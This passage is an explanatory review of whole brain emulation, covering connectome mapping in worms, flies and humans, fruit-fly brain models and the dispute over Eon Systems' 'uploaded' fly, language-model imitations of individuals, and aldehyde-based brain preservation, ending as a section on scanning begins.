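# Digital Copies of Human Minds: Whole Brain Emulation, Identity, Moral Status and Social Position

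## What a brain emulation is and what kinds of evidence bear on it

Whole brain emulation, popularly called "uploading", is a proposed way of copying a mind by copying the brain that produces it. Researchers would measure a particular person's brain in fine detail, build a computer model of its parts and connections, and run the model, which should then behave much as that person would have. Nobody has done this for a human being. The most advanced working models are of worms, fish larvae and fruit flies, and they reproduce only some of what those animals do. The idea interests philosophers and economists as well as neuroscientists, because software is easy to store, speed up and duplicate, and much of ethics and law is based on the assumption that a person cannot be stored, sped up or duplicated.

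An emulation is one running model of this kind. The original is the biological person whose brain was measured, and a copy is an emulation made from those measurements or from another emulation.

### Neurons, synapses and the three steps

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A neuron receives signals through branched fibres called dendrites and sends its own along another fibre, the axon, mostly as brief electrical pulses, or "spikes". A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes its signal to another. Synapses differ in strength, and learning changes those strengths. Plasticity includes these changes as well as the growth and loss of connections. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

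*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps. Researchers first record activity in the living brain, either with electrodes or by filming neurons that carry fluorescent indicators. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and watch how the rest of the network responds, which separates cause from correlation. The second step, mapping, happens after death. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometres thick, and image each section in an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its errors. This is called destructive scanning because it destroys the brain. In the last step, researchers turn the map into a running model in which each neuron responds to its inputs by some mathematical rule, and they use the earlier recordings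 to set the quantities that the map doesn't determine. They test the model against recordings that weren't used to fit it, or give it a simulated or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap that gave the field much of its vocabulary, also listed three capabilities, but its three were scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and running the model. It did not list recording from the living brain, a difference that matters for any copy of a person. A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but it does not by itself reveal how they behave, and Zanichelli and colleagues regard inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem. Researchers can record single neurons in living people only in clinical settings and only in very small volumes of tissue, so a human copy would have to be based almost entirely on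 the map.

### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run programs written for another by reproducing the other machine's low-level workings. In their usage, a simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce those results, at some suitable level of description. Zanichelli and colleagues keep this distinction and add that the modeller must state the level of biophysical detail.

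A footnote in the roadmap gives a stricter version. Let a system have a state x(t) that changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, and let a second rule g produce its output O(t):

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Another system, with state X(t) and rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same as the first system's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so matching the outputs through a clever choice of the output rule G is not enough.

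Taken literally, this definition would make it impossible to emulate a brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny error in the starting state grows until the model no longer resembles the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's error stay below the level of noise already present in the brain. An emulation that met this standard would behave in a way the original might have, though it would not predict what the original will actually do on a given day.

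Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns in text, trained on one person's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none, assuming the scan was good enough to capture such memories. The diary holds too little information to specify the writer's brain, and a fuller diary would not solve the problem. Sandberg and Bostrom compare at least 10^14 synaptic strengths in the brain, distributed over a matrix of 10^22 possible connections, with fewer than 2 × 10^14 bits in a recording of a person's whole life.

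Some current projects with similar names are simulations rather than emulations. Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain on November 2, 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Part of that imaging is functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and oxygenation and cannot resolve single neurons. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues use "digital twin" differently. As The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes their review, a twin represents one living person and must keep changing as new measurements of that person's brain arrive. A whole brain emulation, by contrast, develops independently of the original person once it is running.

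### What a model must contain

Where, then, does emulation begin? Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of their report, set five conditions for a "minimal brain emulation":

- it covers approximately all the neurons in the brain;
- an accurate connectome, down to the synapse, constrains its wiring;
- it represents the diversity of cell types;
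- each neuron is at least a "point neuron", a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires;
- it runs on the timescale of neuronal spikes.

The project's full text sets the threshold for "whole brain" at 90 percent of neurons, while its web summary sets it at 95 percent of neurons across 95 percent of brain volume. Under either threshold, the number of neurons required depends on the species. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, the fruit fly 140,000, the mouse 70 million and a human 86 billion.

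The five conditions don't include plasticity, so a model with frozen synapses could meet them. A human copy of that kind presumably couldn't form lasting memories. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that the bar is low. Meeting it makes a model a candidate for emulation but doesn't show how faithful the model is. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press piece that shares an author with the report, also requires a viable emulation to include plasticity, modulatory systems such as hormones, and certain cells other than neurons. No existing model has all of these.

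Neuron counts mean little on their own, as an example from the same essay shows. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The model was not an emulation of any person's brain. The researchers had no human connectome to build from, so they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

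The roadmap's answer to how much detail an emulation needs rests on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that at some level between atoms and the whole brain, the larger dynamics stop depending on the finer ones. Engineers rely on this when they emulate an old computer by reproducing its bits and ignoring the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids have no such level, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains don't either. They laid out eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules of thought down to quantum interactions, and informally polled the experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Most chose levels four to six, which cover networks of spiking neurons, the electrical properties of their membranes, and the concentrations of chemicals inside the cells. The poll recorded only opinions, and the 2025 report still treats the question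 as open.

### How the idea developed

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea of brain emulation to J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts without any break in consciousness. Novelists took up the idea from the 1950s, and philosophers later used it as a thought experiment. The first careful technical analysis was a 1989 report by Ralph Merkle, who expected a complete analysis of the human brain's cellular connections within a few decades. Around the same time, Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* popularized a detailed scenario in which software replaces a conscious brain neuron by neuron.

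In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson considered the social effects of uploading and argued that cheap copying of workers would transform wages and population. He compared an upload to software that a programmer moves to a new machine without understanding how it works. Hanson assumed that uploads would arrive before human-level artificial intelligence. AI has so far advanced much faster than brain emulation, which weakens the scenario as a forecast, but the questions about copying do not depend on which comes first.

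The 2007 workshop led to the roadmap a year later. Its organisers deliberately set aside identity, ethics and economics, in the hope that a better understanding of the brain would come first. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues also left out ethics, consciousness and the preservation of personality. They estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The field's two main technical documents are therefore about whether and how to build an emulation, and readers have to look elsewhere for an account of what one would be.

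### Five questions and the evidence for each

People who ask whether uploading "would work" may be asking any of five things: whether anyone can make a digital copy of a human mind, whether the copy would be the same person as the original, whether it would matter morally, what it would do and earn, and who would hold power in a society that contained copies. No human emulation exists, so the evidence on all five questions is indirect, and it differs from one question to the next.

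Whether a copy is possible is a matter for experiment and engineering. Animal work can show whether a model that starts from a connectome behaves like the animal, and fruit fly models already do for a few behaviours. Estimates of scanning and computing needs extend these results to human scale. Failures would also be useful evidence. Sandberg and Bostrom list their assumptions, such as that a computer can compute whatever the brain does, so that experiments can show if any are false.

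Identity is harder to test, and the word has two meanings that are easily confused. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *The Unimportance of Identity*, illustrates them with two white billiard balls. The balls may be exactly alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity, but they are not the same ball, which would be numerical identity. If one is painted red, it is no longer like it was, but it is still the same ball. A perfect copy of a person would be exactly like the original at the moment of copying. The dispute is over whether the copy would also be the original, still alive.

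Many philosophers hold that a person persists through psychological continuity, meaning links such as memories, intentions and character traits that last over time. The links need only overlap, forming what the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) entry calls a chain. A woman of eighty who remembers nothing of being five can still be the same person if she remembers being forty and at forty remembered being five. Others hold that a person lasts only as long as a particular body or living organism. Building a copy would not show which view is right because, as Parfit points out, any replica would believe itself to be the original, whether or not it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* notes that matching fingerprints may be good evidence that two descriptions fit one man, but having those fingerprints is not what makes him that man. The evidence on identity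 consists mostly of thought experiments, which Parfit thinks reveal what people believe about identity, not what is true of it.

How a copy should be treated depends on its moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that there is a reason not to make it suffer whatever the consequences for anyone else. Some philosophers think moral status comes in degrees. A copy's status depends heavily on whether it could feel anything, and the central theory on that question is functionalism, which holds that what makes something a pain or a belief is the role it plays in a system, not what the system is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple account of pain as the state that injury tends to cause and that tends to produce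 distress, a wish for relief, and wincing. On this account, anything with a state in that role is in pain, whether the role is filled by neurons or silicon. An emulation that reproduces the right roles therefore has a mind if functionalism is true, but even a flawless emulation might feel nothing if it is false.

Sandberg and Bostrom expect that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence that different materials can support the same mental states. That seems too hopeful because, as Hanson had noted, a copy must act like the original and so must act as if it feels. Its protests and tears would be the same whether or not it felt anything. The question therefore has to be decided mostly by arguments about consciousness, and surveys can measure only what experts and the public currently believe.

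Questions about work and pay depend much less on philosophy. The roadmap describes a "social role-fit" emulation that could do all the tasks of some normally human job, and Sandberg and Bostrom think this involves no strong metaphysical assumption. An employer could hire copies while philosophers were still arguing about whether they were conscious. The evidence comes from economic models, which derive wages and growth from assumptions about the cost of running a copy and about who agrees to be copied. What is known about human workers would also apply at first, because a copy would begin with the original's memories, skills and desires, but it would become a less reliable guide as the copy's life diverged from the original's.

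The evidence on power comes from existing law, models of bargaining, and the history of how societies have treated newcomers and displaced groups. In 1994 Hanson asked which copies should be punished for a crime that one of them commits, and what happens to "one man, one vote" when a voter can copy himself. No court, legislature or society on record has dealt with a person who could do this, so each comparison with the past needs an argument for why it should hold.

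## What experiments on animal brains and imitated people have shown

Researchers now have wiring maps of the whole nervous systems of a worm and a fruit fly, partial recordings of brain activity from several species, and computer models that reproduce a few behaviours of these small animals. They have mapped only a tiny piece of human cortex. Using a different approach, they have also set up language models to answer questions as a particular person would. Few people dispute these results, but there is disagreement over what a model has to get right before its success counts as evidence that it copies a brain.

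### Wiring maps from worm to human

John White and colleagues published the first connectome in 1986, after fifteen years of work. It maps the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the usual count. The team traced cells by hand through printed electron micrographs, using coloured pens. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, they found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. They combined data from several worms, so the map describes no single animal. Later teams have mapped about ten individuals, and as many as 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age. Nobody yet knows how much those differences matter to a model, which is a problem for anyone hoping to copy an individual.

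The fruit fly *Drosophila* came next. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium, an international collaboration, published a map of one adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and around 50 million chemical synapses, according to the University of Vermont's *Larner scientist maps fruit fly brain*. The map stopped at the neck, so it left out the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord, which sends detailed commands to the legs and wings. Two papers in 2026 added the cord.

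*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in Nature in June, maps a second female fly. A team of 155 proofreaders spent about three and a half years correcting the software's errors, and 155,916 neurons have now had at least a rough check. The map of synapses is less complete, since only 18 percent of those detected join two identified cells. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in Cell in September, maps the brain and cord of a male fly. According to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), the male map contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, making it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

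The female brain-and-cord map also suggests that a copy of the brain alone would omit much of what controls a fly. Its synapse counts provide an estimate of how strongly each neuron could influence every other, across some 24 billion pairs. By this measure, the strongest influences on motor neurons come from sensors in the same part of the body, forming tight local loops. Longer-range neurons link these loops, and brain regions involved in learning and navigation supervise them. These estimates come from anatomy and, as the paper stresses, are no substitute for experiments.

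Several teams have imaged the whole brain of a vertebrate, the larval zebrafish, and are still proofreading the results. Complete maps of mammal brains are much further off. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human piece is also about a cubic millimetre, from the temporal cortex. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, of which proofreaders have fully checked 104.

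### How much activity anyone has recorded

A modeller needs recordings from the living brain as well as the wiring, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and simultaneously. The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with the fly maps of 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Most neurons recorded individually at one time |
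|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | Whole nervous system | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80 percent of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 160,000 with the nerve cord | Brain and nerve cord, one female and one male | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2 percent of the brain | About a million, or 1 percent |
| Human | 86 billion | About 0.00007 percent of the brain | Very small samples, in clinical settings only |

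Even these shares overstate what the recordings contain. Most recordings are films of fluorescent indicators that last minutes or hours. They usually run at 1 to 30 frames a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes in many neurons. One of the better worm datasets covers roughly 150 head neurons in each of about 60 freely moving worms, filmed for 16 minutes each at 1.7 frames a second.

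In the worm, a neuron's activity often doesn't follow from its wiring, which makes better recordings more important. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to switch on worm neurons while imaging the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often travelled differently from what the anatomy predicted, because neurons also communicate through chemicals that they release outside synapses.

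### Forty years with the worm's map

The worm *C. elegans* is a discouraging precedent for whole brain emulation. Modellers have had its wiring diagram since 1986, and its nervous system is small enough for an ordinary computer to handle easily, but no one has yet emulated it faithfully.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, models a worm from its ion channels (pores that carry electrical current through a cell's membrane) up to its moving body. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the current version signals run only from the nervous system to the body. Researchers have measured so few of the real worm's ion channels that the project had to use values from other species.

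BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, simulates how a worm's brain, body and surroundings affect one another. It models 136 neurons in fine detail, connects them to a body with 96 muscles, and produces the zigzag path of a worm following a chemical trail. Zhao and colleagues checked their single-neuron models against electrical recordings from five neurons. They then adjusted the model's synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so part of the agreement comes from fitting.

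Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the next moment of brain activity, without modeling the underlying biology. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. By their scaling estimate, extending that to around two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

Part of the difficulty is specific to the worm. Many of its neurons signal by graded changes in voltage instead of spikes, and it relies heavily on neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that none of these simulations include. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed to stimulate the worm's neurons systematically and measure how each one turns inputs into outputs. They expect this to take thousands of hours of experiments.

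### From sugar to the proboscis in a model fly

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled a much larger brain in a much cruder way. They gave all 127,400 proofread neurons in the FlyWire map the same simple behaviour and tested how much the wiring alone could explain.

Each neuron in the model is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. It adds up its inputs as a voltage, which leaks away if nothing more arrives, and it fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. For neuron i, with voltage v_i and incoming drive g_i:

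dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

When a neuron j upstream fires, g_i jumps by an amount w_ji after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds:

w_ji = (+1 or −1) × (number of synapses from j to i) × W_syn

The sign is positive if neuron j excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. The resting voltage V_rest is −52 millivolts and the threshold is −45. After firing, a neuron returns to rest and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. The leak has a time constant T of 20 milliseconds, and the drive fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. The strength of one synapse, W_syn, is 0.275 millivolts. With these values, a single spike raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts per synapse. One neuron would need around 160 synapses onto another to make it fire with a single spike, so several spikes usually have to arrive close together.

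The wiring and synapse counts come from the scanned brain. Software predicted from the images which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, and the team used that prediction to set the neuron's connections as excitatory or inhibitory. The voltages and time constants come from earlier fly experiments and models, and the team applied the same values to every cell. The only free parameter was W_syn, which Shiu and colleagues set so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive the motor neuron MN9 to about 80 percent of its maximum.

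The rest of the model is based on assumptions, including that each neuron either excites or inhibits all its targets, that glutamate always inhibits, and that a neuron without input is silent. The model leaves out gap junctions, neuropeptides, learning and the shapes of the cells. It falls short of the standard that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a minimal brain emulation, if only because it has no real diversity of cell types.

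When a hungry fly tastes sugar, the motor neuron MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis. In their model, Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons on one side fire at random moments at a chosen average rate. Each spike slightly affects the neurons downstream, those that reach threshold pass the signal on, and after a few relays it reaches the neurons that drive MN9. Raising the rate from 10 to 200 spikes a second increases the number of neurons that respond across the whole brain from 45 to 455, and makes MN9 fire faster. The MN9 on the side opposite the sugar fires more strongly, which fits the way a real fly curves its proboscis towards food.

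Because the team had tuned W_syn on this pathway, the finding that sugar activates MN9 proves little by itself. Their control is more informative. They randomly shuffled the connection strengths, keeping the overall distribution the same, and repeated the run 100 times. Sugar activated MN9 every time with the true wiring, but only once with shuffled wiring. The true wiring had some advantage because W_syn had been chosen for it, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

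The team then tested the model on living flies engineered so that red light switches on a chosen type of neuron. They switched on 106 types in turn and watched for the rostrum to lift. The model predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 of them did, but so did 4 of the 95 other types. The predictions were about 95 percent correct, though always predicting "no movement" would have been 87 percent correct, because most cell types cause no visible movement.

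Some of the other predictions were less likely to be right by chance. Earlier work had linked a little-understood group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, with attraction to low salt, but in the model they suppressed MN9 unless the sugar signal was strong. In real flies, activating these neurons likewise reduced feeding on weak sugar solution but did not stop it on strong solution. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same relay cell. The model predicted that only one group would activate it strongly, and imaging in live flies confirmed this.

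Of the 164 testable predictions, 91 percent agreed with experiment, or 84 percent when the 106-type screen is excluded. Changing W_syn by 30 percent in either direction lowered agreement only to between 85 and 88 percent. The assumption that glutamate is inhibitory mattered more. When the team made it excitatory instead, bitter taste and Ir94e no longer suppressed feeding.

The model's failures make sense given what it leaves out. One cell type, Phantom, triggers feeding in real flies, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. Activating Phantom in the model has no effect because the second cell is already silent. Another type, Usnea, appears to work through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to perform badly wherever background inhibition or chemical modulation matters, and they do not trust its absolute firing rates. The model is good evidence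 that wiring carries a great deal of information about short, reflex-like pathways, but it provides little evidence about memory or anything else that depends on a fly's history.

### Eon's virtual fly

Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup where Philip Shiu is head of engineering, gave the model a virtual body. On March 8, 2026, its chief executive, Michael Andregg, brought the work to a much larger audience by announcing that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. A video showed a virtual fly walking across sand towards food, pausing to clean itself and then eating, beside a display of flickering neurons. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Andregg called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", but conceded that it could not form long-term memories.

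Andregg gave no source for the 91 percent. It matches the share of Shiu and colleagues' predictions that held up. If it comes from there, it measures how well a model without a body predicted the results of experiments on two circuits, not how the virtual fly behaves.

Two days later the company explained how the system works in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It runs in a loop with four parts:

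- events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust settling on the antennae, activate the matching sensory neurons;
- the Shiu model computes the brain's response;
- software reads a few output neurons and turns their activity into simple commands for the body;
- the body moves, which changes what the fly senses next.

Brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds, which the company says may be too slow for some behaviours. The body is NeuroMechFly, a physics-based model with 87 joints that other researchers had already built from an X-ray scan of a real fly.

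The commands pass through very few cells. A real fly has about 1,300 descending neurons, which run from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon uses two types for steering (DNa01 and DNa02), one for forward speed (oDN1), a small group for cleaning the antennae, and MN9 for feeding. These cells adjust controllers that developers had already trained to imitate the movements of real flies, rather than moving the legs directly. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without modelling the engine.

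Eon openly acknowledges limits that are hard to reconcile with the announcement two days earlier. It chose some of the links between neurons and movements by hand and "somewhat arbitrarily". A second model, of the fly's visual system, feeds activity into the brain, but that activity is "decorative" for now because it hardly affects what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing. Eon says that nobody should yet take its results as proof that structure alone can recover everything a fly does.

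### The argument over the word "uploaded"

Neuroscientists objected quickly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, in Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston's newsletter Preserving Hope, makes probably the most damaging point. Because the body's controllers already produce walking and grooming, the brain model could be replaced by a short script that tells the body to groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward, and the video would look much the same. Eon's system also lacks the roughly 15,000 nerve cord neurons that a real fly uses to turn a command into coordinated steps.

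The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, reaches a similar verdict in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It adds that a body with built-in balance and gait will turn even noisy or badly timed signals into a plausible step, hiding the brain model's errors. The virtual world may also hide them if it offers only one sensible action at a time.

Srinivas Turaga, whose group at the Janelia Research Campus works on connectome models, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). He said that without published details, outsiders could not tell whether Eon's model was any more accurate than a random network.

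Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, had advised Eon privately. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he says the company ignored his most important advice, not to declare an upload without "damn good evidence". He has also argued that measurements of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves have replaced wiring data as the field's main shortage, and that collecting those measurements will take years, possibly decades.

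Shiu has conceded part of this, telling The Transmitter that the system is not a "full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg has defended calling it an upload, saying that uploading is not "a binary concept" and comes in different levels. Preserving Hope replies that, by that standard, the Shiu model was already a partial upload before Eon worked on it, as is any brain model that uses anatomical data.

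Andregg reasonably treats fidelity as a matter of degree. Zanichelli and colleagues also grade models on several scales, from crude to complete, and a yes-or-no label would not help compare two imperfect models. But a scale is useful only if someone defines its levels and measures where a system falls. Eon said it was drafting a framework for specifying fidelity only after it had announced the upload. By any sensible measure, the brain half of its fly is as faithful as the Shiu model, and the demonstration added no test that the brain half could have failed.

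### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington had already begun an experiment that showed that a simulated fly's ability to walk proves little, and rushed it out after Eon's video appeared. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton and colleagues connected the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly body. Sensors measured the angles and movements of the body's joints, and the team randomly assigned these signals to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what each neuron normally detects. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The team left the worm's wiring unchanged and trained the artificial network by deep reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, rewarding it for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies.

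The chimera walked with realistic joint movements and leg coordination. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total, so the model did not capture how a fly's brain controls walking. Brunton and colleagues call the result scientifically meaningless and intend it as a warning to people who build or read about such models.

They also suggest, without having tested it, that a randomly connected network would have served just as well as the worm's, since all the learning happened in the part that drives the legs. One reviewer for eLife, which published the reviews with the paper, asked for runs with a random network, a shuffled connectome and some other simple system in place of the worm. Another pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so their circuits may have supplied a real biological rhythm that the trained network turned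 into steps. In that case the result would not be meaningless, but it might not extend to behaviours such as visual navigation.

Without those controls, nobody can say whether the worm's wiring contributed anything. The narrower conclusion, that realistic movement does not show that the modeled brain is the right one, still holds and applies to Eon's fly with some adjustment. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, whereas the company's account describes controllers trained by imitation and links set by hand. In both accounts, the developers put the ability to walk in parts of the system outside the brain model.

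### Why matching behaviour is weak evidence

An emulation has to share the original's internal rule, but an observer of behaviour sees only the outputs. Many rules can give the same outputs over a limited set of tests, and the simpler the behaviour and its setting, the more rules will pass. Trainable parameters make this worse, because with enough of them between brain and muscle, a modeller can make the body walk well using almost any source of varied signals.

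Interfering with the system is a better test. If silencing a given neuron has the same effect in the model and in the animal, far fewer rival explanations remain. Shiu and colleagues' experiments are therefore stronger evidence than Eon's video, as is their shuffled control, which shows that the result depends on the wiring. A stricter test would compare activity inside the two brains. For example, the Carboncopies Foundation asks whether a digital fly has the same internal compass as a living one. Real flies track their heading with a ring of neurons in which a bump of activity moves round as the fly turns.

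None of the fly work tests whether a model copies an individual. Shiu and colleagues took their wiring from one dead female, their electrical constants from other flies, and their behavioural results from yet others. This is reasonable for studying how flies in general taste sugar. A person who wanted to be copied would care at least as much about what distinguishes their brain from other people's, including its memories. No experiment has yet recovered a known memory from a scanned brain and run it in a model.

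### Language models that imitate particular people

The best-known attempts to reproduce individual people use no brain data. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer ask 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a large language model and asked it to answer further questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions themselves, then again two weeks later.

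The second round set a fair ceiling for the model's accuracy, because people are not perfectly consistent. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, participants repeated their earlier answers about 81 percent of the time. The model matched those answers about 69 percent of the time. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the widely quoted result that the agents were 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves.

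The equivalent of a shuffled connectome here is a model given much less information about the person. When Park and colleagues supplied only demographic facts such as age, sex and race, the score was 71 percent. The interview therefore added about 14 points, which is a real gain, but most of the full score did not depend on anything the person had said. The agents were also weaker at predicting people's behavior in economic games, where participants decide how to share or risk money.

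Later work was less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng and colleagues built language-model "twins" of people from their extensive earlier survey answers, then compared the twins with the originals in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2. The twins also differed less from one another than the people did. Detailed personal information helped predict how people would differ from one another, but did little to help predict each person's exact answer.

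A score of 85 percent and a correlation of 0.2 can both be correct, because many survey questions have an answer that most people give. A model can match most individuals by giving that answer, without any information specific to them. The fly screen had the same weakness, with "no movement" as the common answer. Correlation removes much of this advantage because it measures whether the twin's answers differ from the average when the original person's do.

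More accurate twins would be useful to pollsters and perhaps to grieving relatives. But a twin with a perfect survey score would still not be an emulation, because its answers, like those of the model trained on a diary, come from patterns in a vast body of other people's text, adjusted with a few hours of one person's words.

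## Estimates of what copying a human brain would take, and when

An emulation, unlike a language-model twin, has to start from the brain. Its makers would have to preserve that brain, scan it, turn the scans into a wiring map, supply rules for how its neurons behave and change, and run the result on computers. Researchers can roughly estimate what most of these steps would take, but not supplying the rules, because nobody knows how accurate they would have to be.

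### Preserving the brain

Within minutes of the heart stopping, the brain's smallest blood vessels swell and clog, so preservatives pumped into the body no longer reach much of the brain. Conventional cryonics, which stores people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, has a second problem because it replaces the water in the brain with a cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze. This dries the tissue so badly that microscopists struggle to tell which neurons a synapse connects.

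Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation avoids the drying. Aurelia Song and Greg Fahy published the method in 2015 while working at 21st Century Medicine, a Californian company. Technicians flush out the blood and pump in an aldehyde, which binds proteins and other large molecules in place. This stops decay, so they can add the cryoprotectant slowly enough to avoid damage. They then cool the brain until it sets like glass, without ice crystals. The brain will never work again, but a copy needs only its structure. Researchers who want living tissue use other methods, and Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Hirngewebe einfrieren* describes mouse brain tissue whose neurons signalled again after days in a glassy state.

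The best evidence for the method comes from a prize competition. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*, entrants had to preserve the connectome of a whole large mammal brain. Song writes in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* that the foundation's Kenneth Hayworth watched her preserve a rabbit and a pig over three days, secured the samples with tamper-proof stickers, and imaged randomly chosen pieces himself. He and the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung traced neurons through the images and awarded her the prize. They examined only samples because nobody can yet image a whole pig brain at that resolution.

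Song had started the pumps before those animals died, which the law does not allow with people. She spent nine years adapting the method for use after death. Experiments on rats showed that preservation has to begin within about twelve minutes of the heart stopping, with a blood thinner given beforehand. In a pig, her team finished the surgery in four and a half minutes and obtained images in which the neurons appear traceable. In her best human result, she reached the body of a 46-year-old man 90 minutes after his death. Some regions of his brain took up no preservative, and Hayworth judged that even the better regions were not traceable. Soaking the brain instead of pumping fluid through its vessels is slow. *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* reports that cryoprotectant needs about ten months to spread through a fixed human brain.

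Nectome, the company Song founded, plans to avoid the delay through assisted dying. A terminally ill client would travel to Oregon and drink prescribed drugs, and a surgical team would start work as soon as a nurse pronounced death. The company would keep the body at about −30 °C, which is warmer than cryonic storage and needs only industrial freezers. Max Harms's *Nectome* gives the price as $250,000, with early sales from $20,000 in spring 2026. Sparks Brain Preservation, a rival non-profit, charges $45,000 for chemical fixation, according to its *Services* page.

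Harms, an AI safety researcher who bought two of the early places, found in March 2026 that Nectome had never carried out its preservation procedure on a client. Nectome's pigs were young and healthy and had not died from swallowed drugs, which can take hours to work in people. Harms estimated a 45 percent chance that full preservation would fail in at least a quarter of cases. Later in the year, Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife* still described preservation as a service Nectome did not provide.

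### Scanning it

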